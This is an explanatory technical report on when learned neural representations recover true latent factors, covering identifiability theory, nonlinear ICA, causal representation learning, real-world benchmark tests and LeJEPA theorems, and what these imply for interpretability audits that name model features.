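# Identifiability of True Latent Features in Learned Representations, and What It Means for Auditing

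## What does it mean for a representation to recover the true features?

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, into lists of numbers that are easier to work with. A neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, learns the conversion from examples, and the list it produces for an input is that input's representation. Researchers often have reason to think that the data arose from a smaller set of underlying quantities, such as the positions of objects in a scene, and want to know whether the learned numbers match them. This question has an answer when the representation is identifiable, meaning that the training setup determines it up to a known and simple ambiguity. The idea of identifiability comes from statistics and econometrics and is older than deep learning. It has become a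 concern in AI safety because researchers now inspect the insides of trained models and label what they find.

### The setup

A fixed camera might photograph a robot arm in a room where only the angle of the arm and the brightness of the lamp above it change. These are the latent factors, or true factors, z = (z₁, z₂). The room, lens and sensor turn each pair of values into an image x = g(z), where g is the mixing function. This function is highly nonlinear, since a small turn of the arm moves edges across pixels, while a change in the lamp's brightness scales nearly all the pixel values at once. A learner is given only x, not z or g.

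The encoder f is the trained network, and f(x) is the representation, which here is again two numbers. The composition h(z) = f(g(z)) maps the true angle and brightness directly to the learned coordinates, so it shows what happened to the factors. This setup follows Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), whose *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* is a theoretical study of one training method. Ideally, h(z) would equal z, but they note that this is too much to expect because some symmetries cannot be detected from the data.

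In the worked numbers below, both factors vary independently, with mean zero and variance one.

### Identifiability concerns every solution that fits

Identifiability is a property of the whole set of solutions that fit the data equally well, not of one particular trained network. Under the textbook definition, given by Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if any two parameter values that produce the same distribution of observations must be equal.

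Their example is a coin. If the parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it, and the model is identifiable. Their second case replaces the coin with a program that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads when the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives about 84% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. More tosses or a better fitting algorithm would not distinguish the two.

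Learned representations have the same problem on a larger scale. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder f that compresses an image x and a decoder d that rebuilds it, trained to minimize the error ‖x − d(f(x))‖². For any invertible function a, replacing the encoder with a∘f and the decoder with d∘a⁻¹ leaves the error unchanged for every image, because a⁻¹ undoes a. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if one solution has one coordinate we would name "speech" and a second we would name "music", an equally good solution blends the two.

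Constraining the representation further rules out some of the alternatives that fit the data equally well, but not always all of them. For example, training might also force the coordinates to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), which depends only on the length of the vector, and rotation doesn't change length. So rotating the factors and undoing the rotation in the decoder changes no statistic of the data. Factor analysts encountered this "factor rotation" problem decades before deep learning.

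Exact uniqueness is rare, so it is more useful to say that a representation is identifiable *up to* a class of changes. As Klindt and colleagues stress, this class depends on the world and the learner together. With no extra conditions on either, nonlinear mixing leaves the class too large to be useful, as the next section explains.

### What each ambiguity leaves readable

If h can be any invertible function, the representation loses no information, because different scenes still get different representations. But it can mix the factors. Suppose the first coordinate is z₁ + z₂² and the second is z₂, where z₁ is the arm's angle and z₂ is the brightness. Subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first gives the angle exactly. But with Gaussian factors, the first coordinate has variance 3, of which the angle contributes 1 and the squared brightness 2, so the best linear prediction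 explains only a third of the angle's variance. Someone who sees only the first coordinate can tell that two images with different values differ in some factor, but very little else.

The factors are easier to recover if h is an invertible linear map, h(z) = Mz, a case called linear identifiability. Turning the arm by one unit then shifts the representation by the same vector at any lamp brightness, and a linear formula recovers each factor exactly. Single coordinates may still be mixtures, which is why *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) reserves the word "disentangled" for a stronger condition. Distances can also mislead, because M can shrink the effect of one factor. If the coordinates are z₁ and z₁ + 0.1z₂, they look like two copies of one feature (their correlation is about 0.995), and the brightness affects only the small difference between them. Subtracting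 one from the other and multiplying by ten recovers the brightness, but also amplifies any noise.

A rotation, possibly with a reflection, is a linear map that preserves distances and angles. A representation that differs from the true features only by such a map therefore has the true nearest neighbors and clusters, but not the true coordinates. After a 45° rotation, the coordinates become (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and the arm and the lamp each account for half the variance of each coordinate. A person who sorts the images by the first coordinate will find raised arms under bright light at the top, and may well label the coordinate "raised arm in bright light." The label fits those images, but it doesn't show that a raised arm under a dim lamp, with z = (1, −1), has a first coordinate of zero, the same as the average scene.

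Each learned coordinate carries one true factor only when the remaining freedom is reordering and rescaling. *DCI-ES* (2022), a framework for scoring representations, gives a slightly looser version for nonlinear settings, in which each coordinate is an invertible function of one true factor. This report calls both factor-by-factor identifiability. Either version lets a reader follow the arm's angle in one coordinate without interference from the lamp. Neither determines which coordinate tracks the angle, which direction it runs or what units it uses, and under the looser version, equal steps in the coordinate need not be equal steps in the angle. Training cannot settle the direction because, as *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) observes, an object's horizontal position has no reason to run left to right rather than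 right to left.

These classes are not perfectly nested (stretching a coordinate is linear but is not a rotation), and not every task requires the narrowest one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two categories requires recovery only up to a linear map and a shift. Steering, which adds a vector to a network's internal numbers to change its output, may only require related concepts to share a block of coordinates. Editing one piece of stored knowledge requires recovering the individual elements.

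### Decodable, separate, used

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish whether a factor can be read from the representation, whether it has its own coordinate, and whether the model uses it.

The standard way to read a named variable from a representation is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict it. If the probe succeeds on held-out data, the variable is decodable. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so its success also means that the variable is easy to extract.

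A linear probe can decode a feature that has no coordinate of its own. In the representation turned by 45°, a linear probe recovers arm and lamp perfectly, although every coordinate mixes them. A good score also doesn't show that the probe relies on the named variable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may be picking up word identity, with the category as a by-product. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a partial check in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy comes more from its own capacity than from the representation.

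Low scores can also mislead, by understating what a representation holds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two rare, independent events, such as an overextended arm and a failed lamp, each have the value 1 when they happen and 0 otherwise. The representation is a single number, the first value minus the second. A decoder that reads positive numbers as the first event and negative numbers as the second errs only when both happen together. If each event has probability p, the decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear probe explains 50%, however rare the events are, so an investigator who used only a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the representation captures just half of the variance.

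Whether the network uses a feature is a separate question, which depends on what the rest of the network does with the information. A controller that moves the arm might have a coordinate that tracks the lamp perfectly but has no effect on its decisions. It might also depend on the angle without having a coordinate for it, since the next layer can undo a rotation with one matrix multiplication. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that early probing work had largely assumed that networks use the information that can be decoded from them.

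Testing for use takes an intervention. *Amnesic probing*, the method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020), finds the direction w along which a linear probe reads a property, subtracts the component of the representation r along it,

r′ = r − (r·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and runs the rest of the network on r′. Repeating the step with fresh probes removes whatever linear trace remains. Applied to a language model, the test showed that some properties mattered for word prediction, but that the model made no use of others, such as phrase markers, which a probe could read. Barez and colleagues add a caution about null results: if behavior does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. The removal can also damage neighboring information, in which case a drop in performance proves less than it appears to. A complementary test transplants the component from one input into another and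 checks whether the output follows.

Even a clean result here does not show whether the direction matches a true factor of the world, because the network may use a blend of arm and lamp.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

If training recovered the true factors every time, independent runs would agree. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and recovery of the true factors structural identifiability. A model is statistically identifiable if any two encoders that minimize the training loss match to within a small error after one of them undergoes some transformation from an allowed class. It is structurally identifiable if every such encoder matches the true factors to within a small error after some allowed transformation. Earlier statisticians mostly cared about the first property and econometricians about the second, and papers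 on learned representations have often used one word for both.

If two encoders f and f′ both recover the true factors z up to rotation, they also agree with each other up to rotation. Suppose A(f(x)) = z and A′(f′(x)) = z for some rotations A and A′. Then f(x) = A⁻¹(A′(f′(x))), and doing one rotation and undoing another is itself a rotation. Comparing two runs is therefore a practical test. If they differ by more than the allowed class of transformations, which here is rotations, at least one of them has failed to recover the factors.

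Training runs can agree with one another without recovering the true features. Nelson and colleagues use the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. If the truth is y = x³ and x is a standard Gaussian, every analyst with enough data will arrive at y = 3x, which is wrong by 2 at x = 1. Representations can share an error in the same way. If the lamp's brightness and the arm's height always increased together across the training images, each run could learn the same single quantity, and that agreement would not be evidence that the runs had isolated either factor. Joshi and colleagues make the corresponding point about text in which sentiment and topic always change together.

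The distinction is awkward because usually only agreement between training runs is easy to measure. In the robot room, someone can measure the arm's angle with a protractor, but nobody has a list of the true concepts for a language model. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) conclude in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that structural identifiability is then impossible to evaluate. Anyone can train twice and compare the results, so agreement is the evidence researchers can usually get. This comparison can refute a claim of recovery far more decisively than it can support one.

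### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

In self-supervised prediction, a network learns from unlabeled data by predicting one part of it from another, such as the next frame of a video from the current one. Its training signal doesn't include the angle or the brightness, so the network captures information about them only when that information helps with the prediction.

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment and observes what follows. The program driving the arm's motors would be an agent. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts this rule.

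The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and it defines the goal. For example, a robot arm might receive 1 when its gripper touches a cup and 0 otherwise. The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards under its policy, V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses the difference between reward and value. When the gripper is one step short of the cup, the arm has received no reward yet, but its state already has a high value.

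A world model is a model of how the environment's state changes under the agent's actions. An agent may use an explicit one to plan, or its behavior may imply one. Researchers use the term loosely, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) proposes a stricter test. In its example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the network has a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's place on a floor plan, and if that state is not a trivial by-product of the data or the task.

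### A label is a claim about recovery

An audit is an investigation of what a trained model represents, what goals it has, or how it would behave, done to support a claim about that model. The auditor might be the developer's safety team or an outside organization, and the claim might be as narrow as "this model does not store the speaker's identity".

Some such claims require showing only that the information is there. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider searching for encoded sensitive information a proper use of a probe. They consider evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results an improper use.

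Naming a feature requires much more evidence than a probe provides. Calling coordinate 12 "the overextended-arm feature" implies that it tracks that factor alone, and that an equally good solution would contain the same feature, up to reordering and rescaling. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods could support. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, but a reader who has to approve a model based on a label cannot tell which is the cause. If the representation is actually a rotation of the true features, coordinate 12 could mix arm extension with lighting, and an alarm based on it could fail to go off whenever the arm overextends in the dark.

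## Why is data alone not enough, and what extra information makes recovery possible?

An encoder can mix arm extension with lighting because, in many settings, a mixture of the true factors explains the data as well as the factors themselves do. Suppose the arm's angle z₁ and the lamp's brightness z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Rotating them by 45° gives u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the rotated pair has the same distribution as the true pair.

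If R is the rotation, so that u = Rz, then the factors u with the mixing function g∘R⁻¹ produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as the true factors z with g. More images therefore wouldn't help a learner choose between these two descriptions of the room.

### Independence is enough only when the mixing is linear

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the statistical study of how to recover independent factors from mixtures of them. When the mixing is linear, the rotation problem arises only with Gaussian factors. Suppose instead that both factors are uniform between −1 and 1, so the possible scenes fill a square, which a 45° rotation turns into a diamond. When the rotated coordinate u₁ is at its maximum, √2, both true factors equal 1 and the other rotated coordinate, u₂, must be 0, whereas when u₁ is 0, u₂ can lie anywhere between −√2 and √2. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated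 but dependent, so they can be ruled out by searching for independent coordinates.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the general intuition using the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, more Gaussian than its parts, so the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements are the original factors. Recovery is guaranteed up to order, sign and scale, even if one factor is Gaussian.

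A camera mixes factors nonlinearly, and in that case knowing that they are independent and non-Gaussian isn't enough to recover them. Zhang and Chan (2008) describe how to transform each non-Gaussian factor into a Gaussian one, rotate the results, and transform each coordinate again in any way, while keeping the outputs independent. For example, if the arm and lamp factors are both uniform between 0 and 1, the scene (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale. A 45° rotation can take this to (0.91, 0.91), and converting back to the uniform scale gives about (0.82, 0.82). The new coordinates are also independent and uniform, but each depends on both the arm and the lamp.

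Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent coordinates exist for any data and are far from unique. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019) restates the construction, which builds the coordinates one at a time. The first coordinate, y₁, is the percentile of the first measurement, x₁, among all its values, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The second, y₂, is the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same y₁. The third is the percentile of x₃ among cases with the same y₁ and y₂, and so on. A percentile within a group is uniform whichever group it comes from, so the earlier coordinates give no information about the next one.

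For two standard normal measurements with correlation 0.8, the recipe gives y₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6), where Φ converts a standard normal value to its percentile. y₂ is independent of x₁ even though x₂ is not. But the choice to start with x₁ was arbitrary. Starting with x₂, or with some mixture of the two, would give a different set of independent coordinates. If independence were the only criterion, even a raw measurement could count as a true factor, which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*.

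### Twelve thousand models without labels

During the 2010s many deep learning researchers nevertheless hoped to find separate factors from unlabeled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the impossibility result aimed at this work. For any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, infinitely many invertible functions leave that distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old factor, almost everywhere. So if an encoder separates the true factors z, the data can be explained equally well by factors f(z), where f is one of these functions, and the same encoder thoroughly mixes those. Both explanations fit the same images, so the images alone can't show which factors are the true ones, and no encoder can separate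 both sets.

Locatello and colleagues then tested six methods in practice. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a distribution over codes and a penalty pulls the codes towards a simple prior distribution, usually independent Gaussians. The variants add or change penalties to encourage separate factors. The researchers ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets with known factors, and scored the resulting 12,600 models with six measures of separation.

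On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Lucky runs are hard to spot without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with the separation scores. Borrowing good settings from a labeled data set helped only a little. Settings picked for their score on one data set did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% with a new data set, and to 54.9% with both a new data set and a new measure, which is not much better than chance.

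The experiment was limited to simple images (small shapes, rendered cars). The team also fixed the range of penalty strengths in advance, so some method may do better with other settings. But finding those settings would take labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that rivals exist when the mixing function and the data are unrestricted, but not that training will find one. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem holds even with infinite data but does not account for any structure real data may have. A particular network might naturally learn z rather than f(z). For this to happen other than by luck, the network's built-in biases have to match how the data were produced, and the results across random seeds suggest that the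 popular architectures of the time did not reliably provide such a match.

Another way to make recovery possible is to restrict g. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen mentions that the 1999 paper also contained an identifiable version of the problem, which strongly restricted the nonlinearity. Such restrictions can easily be too strong. If g preserves all lengths and angles locally, it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift, so no nonlinearity remains. Later work surveyed by Hyvärinen and colleagues tries milder conditions, such as requiring g to be piecewise linear.

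Limiting g also does not by itself resolve the original Gaussian example. Suppose g may stretch space but must preserve angles locally. If g meets this condition, so does g∘R⁻¹, and the rotated factors still explain the data equally well. To make recovery possible, the assumptions about the factors must change too.

### Labeled changes in conditions

Suppose the images come from two recording sessions and each image carries a label for its session. In the first, both factors have variance 1. In the second, the lamp has a faulty dimmer, so the brightness has variance 4 while the angle still has variance 1. A rotation by an angle t gives the coordinates

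u₁ = z₁ cos t + z₂ sin t and u₂ = −z₁ sin t + z₂ cos t.

In the first session, the covariance of the rotated coordinates is zero for every t. In the second it is (4 − 1) sin t cos t = 1.5 sin(2t). At 45° the covariance is 1.5 and each coordinate has variance 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only rotations by multiples of 90° keep the coordinates uncorrelated in both sessions, and those just swap the factors or flip their signs. The second session rules out the other rotations because it changes the factors' variances differently. If it had raised both variances to 4, the covariance would have stayed at zero for every angle.

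Rotations are only a small part of what a nonlinear encoder could do, and ruling out the rest takes a different argument. The density of an image in a session is the density of its factors multiplied by a term for how much g stretches space at that point. The camera is the same in both sessions, so this term is too, and it cancels when one density is divided by the other:

log [p₂(x)/p₁(x)] = (3/8) z₂² − log 2.

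An image with z₂ = 2 is therefore about 2.2 times as common in the second session as in the first, and an image with z₂ = 0 is half as common. A good classifier trained to guess the session from the image estimates this ratio, so its output depends only on the lamp's brightness, even though its labels record only the session. A third session, with variance 4 for the angle and 1 for the brightness, would isolate z₁² in the same way.

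In general the researcher doesn't know how each factor's distribution changed, so the ratios give only linear mixtures of such terms, which linear ICA can then separate. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof of this, following a 2016 method by Hyvärinen and Morioka. The proof assumes that the segments are known and outnumber the factors, that the factors are independent, and that the changes vary enough that no factor's pattern of change across the segments is a weighted sum of the other factors' patterns. Even then, the method may not fully recover a factor. In the lamp example it recovers only z₂², which is the same whether the lamp is one unit brighter or one unit dimmer than average.

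Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the session label with any observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the time of the recording, or the sound that accompanies an image. They assumed that the factors are independent given u, so log p(z|u) is a sum of terms qᵢ(zᵢ, u), one for each factor. The model is trained to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. With unlimited data and an invertible encoder, this training recovers the individual factors, up to their order and an invertible function of each.

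For n factors, the theorem requires at least 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the slopes and curvatures of the qᵢ are linearly independent. That means five values for the two factors in the robot room and 21 for ten factors. The paper that proves the theorem concedes that this is its only assumption that can't be described as weak or natural. The assumption fails when u acts on each factor through a single term, as it does when only the variance of a Gaussian changes. This happens in the lamp example, which is why that example needed the extra step of linear ICA.

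Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to variational autoencoders in 2020 with the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, whose prior distribution depends on u instead of being fixed. Their theory allows for added noise in the observations and, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, requires the factors to be independent only within each condition, not overall. The 2023 review calls their identifiability results the strongest so far for changing segments. But someone still has to supply u, and u must act on the factors separately.

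### Order in time and paired views

Video already contains auxiliary information, because the previous frame can serve as u. Suppose both factors in the robot room are Gaussian with variance 1, but the arm moves slowly, so its angle has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, while the lamp's correlation is 0.5. After a rotation by t, the covariance between one coordinate now and the other coordinate a frame earlier has size 0.2 sin(2t). Independent factors have zero covariance at every time lag, so this again leaves only the multiples of 90°. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, the lagged covariance would be zero for every rotation.

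Early proofs for nonlinear mixing therefore required every factor to have its own pattern of correlation over time, which Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. In 2017, Hyvärinen and Morioka removed that requirement for factors whose dependence on the past is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Their method trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from pairs with a random time gap. It recovers each factor up to the order of the factors and a one-variable function that always rises or always falls. Unlike the squares above, such a function preserves or reverses the ordering of a factor's values.

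Gresele and colleagues pair two views of the same scene instead of observations from different times. Each view comes from a different unknown mixing function, and noise disturbs each factor separately in at least one view. A classifier learns to distinguish matching views from mismatched ones. Its ideal output is log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂), which is a sum with one factor per term because the noise acts on each factor separately. If the classifier is also built as a sum, with one learned coordinate per term, it can match the ideal output across enough different second views only if each coordinate depends on one factor.

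The noise is essential here because, if the second view were an exact function of the first, the ratio of densities would be zero or infinite everywhere and contain nothing useful. The proof doesn't cover Gaussian noise with fixed variance, which violates its condition, but the factors themselves may be Gaussian.

In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues analyzed ordinary contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar outputs to paired images and dissimilar outputs to unpaired ones. They assumed that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the factors of paired images lie close together, following a particular bell-shaped distribution. Under these assumptions, the best encoder preserves the angles between points, so it recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. This doesn't guarantee recovery of each individual factor, because an even spread over a sphere looks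 the same from every direction. Joint-embedding prediction, which the next section covers, and some methods for extracting concepts from language models also learn from pairs.

### Interventions and sparse mechanisms

In causal representation learning, the factors may influence one another, so methods can't identify them by assuming they are independent. For instance, if the robot's controller raises the arm whenever the lamp is bright, the arm's angle and the lamp's brightness are correlated. Many of these methods instead rely on interventions, in which someone changes one factor at a time.

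An intervention that raises the average angle by 1 and leaves the brightness alone moves both coordinates of the 45° representation, each by about 0.71. Requiring every intervention to act on a single coordinate therefore rules that representation out. In 2023, Buchholz and colleagues proved a result of this kind for factors that influence one another linearly, with Gaussian noise, and that the learner observes through an unknown nonlinear function g. Given data from a separate intervention on each factor, their method should recover the factors and the graph of which factor influences which. Such data are hard to get outside a laboratory, because collecting them requires intervening on factors that nobody has yet identified.

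Other methods assume sparse mechanisms, meaning that few things influence each other directly. The 2021 paper *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* applies this assumption to changes over time. If one motor command moves only the arm and another changes only the lamp, the true coordinates need two arrows from commands to factors, while the rotated ones need four. A penalty on the number of arrows then favors the true coordinates, provided the pattern of arrows is distinctive enough to tell the factors apart. If every command affected both factors, the true coordinates would also need four arrows, so the penalty would not favor them.

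Sparsity can also apply to g itself. Moran and colleagues, for example, limit how many observed variables each factor influences. The robot room would violate that condition because the lamp changes nearly every pixel.

### A test with real light

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on synthetic data generated to fit the methods' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used a physical device instead. Its light tunnel is a long chamber with a colored light source at one end, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera, and several sensors. The experimenters set all five true factors, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the two filters.

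The filters scale the light that reaches the camera in proportion to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, so the overall brightness depends on the difference between the angles. Reflections around the edge of the image reveal the individual positions. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five factors from new images, so the images contained the necessary information. The team also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to separate problems caused by real measurements from other problems. They chose one method from each of three families.

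The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 60,000 images, 10,000 from normal operation and 10,000 from an intervention on each factor. When learned coordinates were matched one to one with factors, the average absolute correlation was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, where 1 is a perfect score. On the real images, five training runs also produced very different causal graphs. Since the main difference between the two data sets was noise, Gamella and colleagues concluded that the method is highly sensitive to it. The theory can handle simple added noise, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated because the light source flickers and the filters change how strongly the flicker and the sensor noise show up.

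The second method, by Yao and colleagues, looks for factors that several views share. It recovered the three colors from the camera images combined with light and current readings. It failed to recover the filter angles, even when the second view was a sensor that reported the angle almost directly. The sensor encoder worked, but the image encoder had not picked up the angles. The method also failed this way on simulated data, so noise can't be the main reason. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles are hard to extract from images without labels, but they call this a guess made after the fact.

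CITRIS, a method for sequences, received 80,000 training steps and a record of which factor the experimenters had intervened on at each step. On average, the group of coordinates it assigned to each factor explained only 9% of that factor's variance on real data and 12% on simulated data. The largest share of variance that any group explained in a factor other than its own averaged 62%. The team could not find the cause.

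These failures do not contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect training. They do bear on whether the methods work outside the conditions they were designed for, and the test was fairly favorable to them. The experimenters drew the factors from distributions that suited each method, so the only remaining mismatch was the physical process that turns factors into measurements. They also searched over training settings and checked their code on synthetic data like that of the original papers. But they tested just one method per family, and for the last two they could not rule out a poor choice of architecture or too little data. The paper was later corrected after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and others. The errata clarify that different tunnel settings do give different images, and correct a statement about the score used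 for the multiview method. The corrected version still reports that all three methods failed to recover the factors consistently.

Later work returned to simulation, with more realistic images. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a benchmark of rendered scenes with known factors, containing 200,000 images and 3 million video frames. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports results on it for methods that combine causal constraints with different training objectives. With a contrastive objective, the learned representation explained 92% of the variance in the true factors in one setting and 94% in another, but the one-to-one correlation scores were only 0.36 and 0.62. If every coordinate were an even blend of eight independent factors, each correlation would be about 0.35. A score of 0.36 could therefore come from a representation that holds nearly all the information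 but has hardly any coordinate that tracks a single factor.

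## When does learning by prediction recover the hidden state of the world?

One kind of predictive training provably learns a representation that matches the true factors up to a rotation, provided the world meets some strict conditions.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training makes the representations of the two frames similar or predictable from each other, without predicting the second frame's pixels. An encoder could satisfy this objective by giving every image the same representation, a failure called collapse. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues worked out when this method recovers the true factors.

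### The world and the objective

Write z for the factors in the first frame and z′ for the factors in the second. The theory makes three assumptions about how they are related:

- Independence: the factors are independent of one another, and each changes without influence from the others.
- Stationarity: z and z′ have the same distribution.
- Additive noise: each factor follows z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where mᵢ is a fixed function and the noise ηᵢ doesn't depend on zᵢ.

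In the Gaussian case, every factor is standard normal and moves by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames. The variance stays at ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. All factors share the same ρ, which turns out to matter.

Training minimizes the alignment loss L = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having a standard Gaussian distribution in N dimensions, where N is the number of factors. The constraint fixes the average squared length of the representations at N, so L = 2N − 2 Σ E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)]. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the sum of each coordinate's correlation with itself across the two frames.

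The Gaussian constraint by itself would do little to recover the factors. One of the test cases rotates each point about the origin by an angle that depends on the point's distance from the origin. This spiral mixes the factors thoroughly, yet its output is exactly Gaussian.

### Why curved features lose correlation

With a single factor, the representation h(z) = z has correlation ρ across frames. A squared feature does worse. Averaging over the noise,

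E[z′² − 1 | z] = ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so its correlation is only ρ². The same pattern holds at every degree. Any function of Gaussian factors with finite variance splits into uncorrelated components of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, built from the Hermite polynomials, and a degree-d component keeps correlation ρᵈ. Products such as z₁z₂ count as degree 2. If w_d is the share of a coordinate's variance at degree d, its total correlation is

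w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only when the coordinate is entirely linear.

Theorem 1 follows almost immediately. The loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that value only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The correlations force each coordinate of h to be linear, and the Gaussian constraint forces the resulting matrix to be orthogonal. The learned coordinates also change from frame to frame by the same rule as the true ones. The proof doesn't require h to be smooth or even continuous, so it covers any network architecture. Klindt and colleagues checked this theorem and their others in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

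Real training stops short of the optimum, and Theorem 3 bounds the damage. Let δ be the excess of the loss over the value for a linear representation with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance of the representation is from the identity matrix. Each unit of variance in curved components adds at least 2(ρ − ρ²) to the loss, so the curved variance is at most D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For some rotation Q, the total error then satisfies

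E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

Suppose there is one factor, ρ = 0.9, and a representation whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic:

h(z) = √0.8 z + √0.2 (z² − 1)/√2.

This function has mean 0 and variance 1, which is enough for ε = 0 in Theorem 3, even though the function isn't exactly Gaussian. Its correlation across frames is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882 instead of 0.9, so the loss is 0.236 instead of 0.2. The excess δ is 0.036, D is 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, and the bound is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. The actual error is (1 − √0.8)² + 0.2, or about 0.21.

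The training signal in this example can also be small. At ρ = 0.99, the same representation has an excess loss of only about 0.004, because a curved feature changes almost as little between nearly identical frames as a straight one does.

### Only Gaussian factors give the linear guarantee

Theorem 2 is the converse. If a world satisfies the three assumptions and every optimal representation is linear in its factors, the factors must be Gaussian. In linear ICA, by contrast, Gaussian factors are the ones that can't be separated.

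The proof uses the fact that alignment picks out the features that change most slowly. For a single factor with density p, the slowest feature always rises or always falls, but it is usually curved. If it is a straight line, az + b, the equation that defines it reduces to

K (log p)′(z) = −λ(z + b/a),

where K is the strength of the noise and λ is the feature's rate of change. Integrating gives a log density that is quadratic in z, which means a Gaussian.

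Gaussian factors are necessary here but not sufficient. Klindt and colleagues credit Siddharth Ancha with a counterexample in which the transition flips the sign of values between −1 and 1 before shrinking them and adding noise. The factors stay Gaussian and satisfy all three assumptions, but Theorem 1 no longer applies. Such jumps can't arise from a process that drifts continuously under constant noise, so they matter less for video than for arbitrary pairs.

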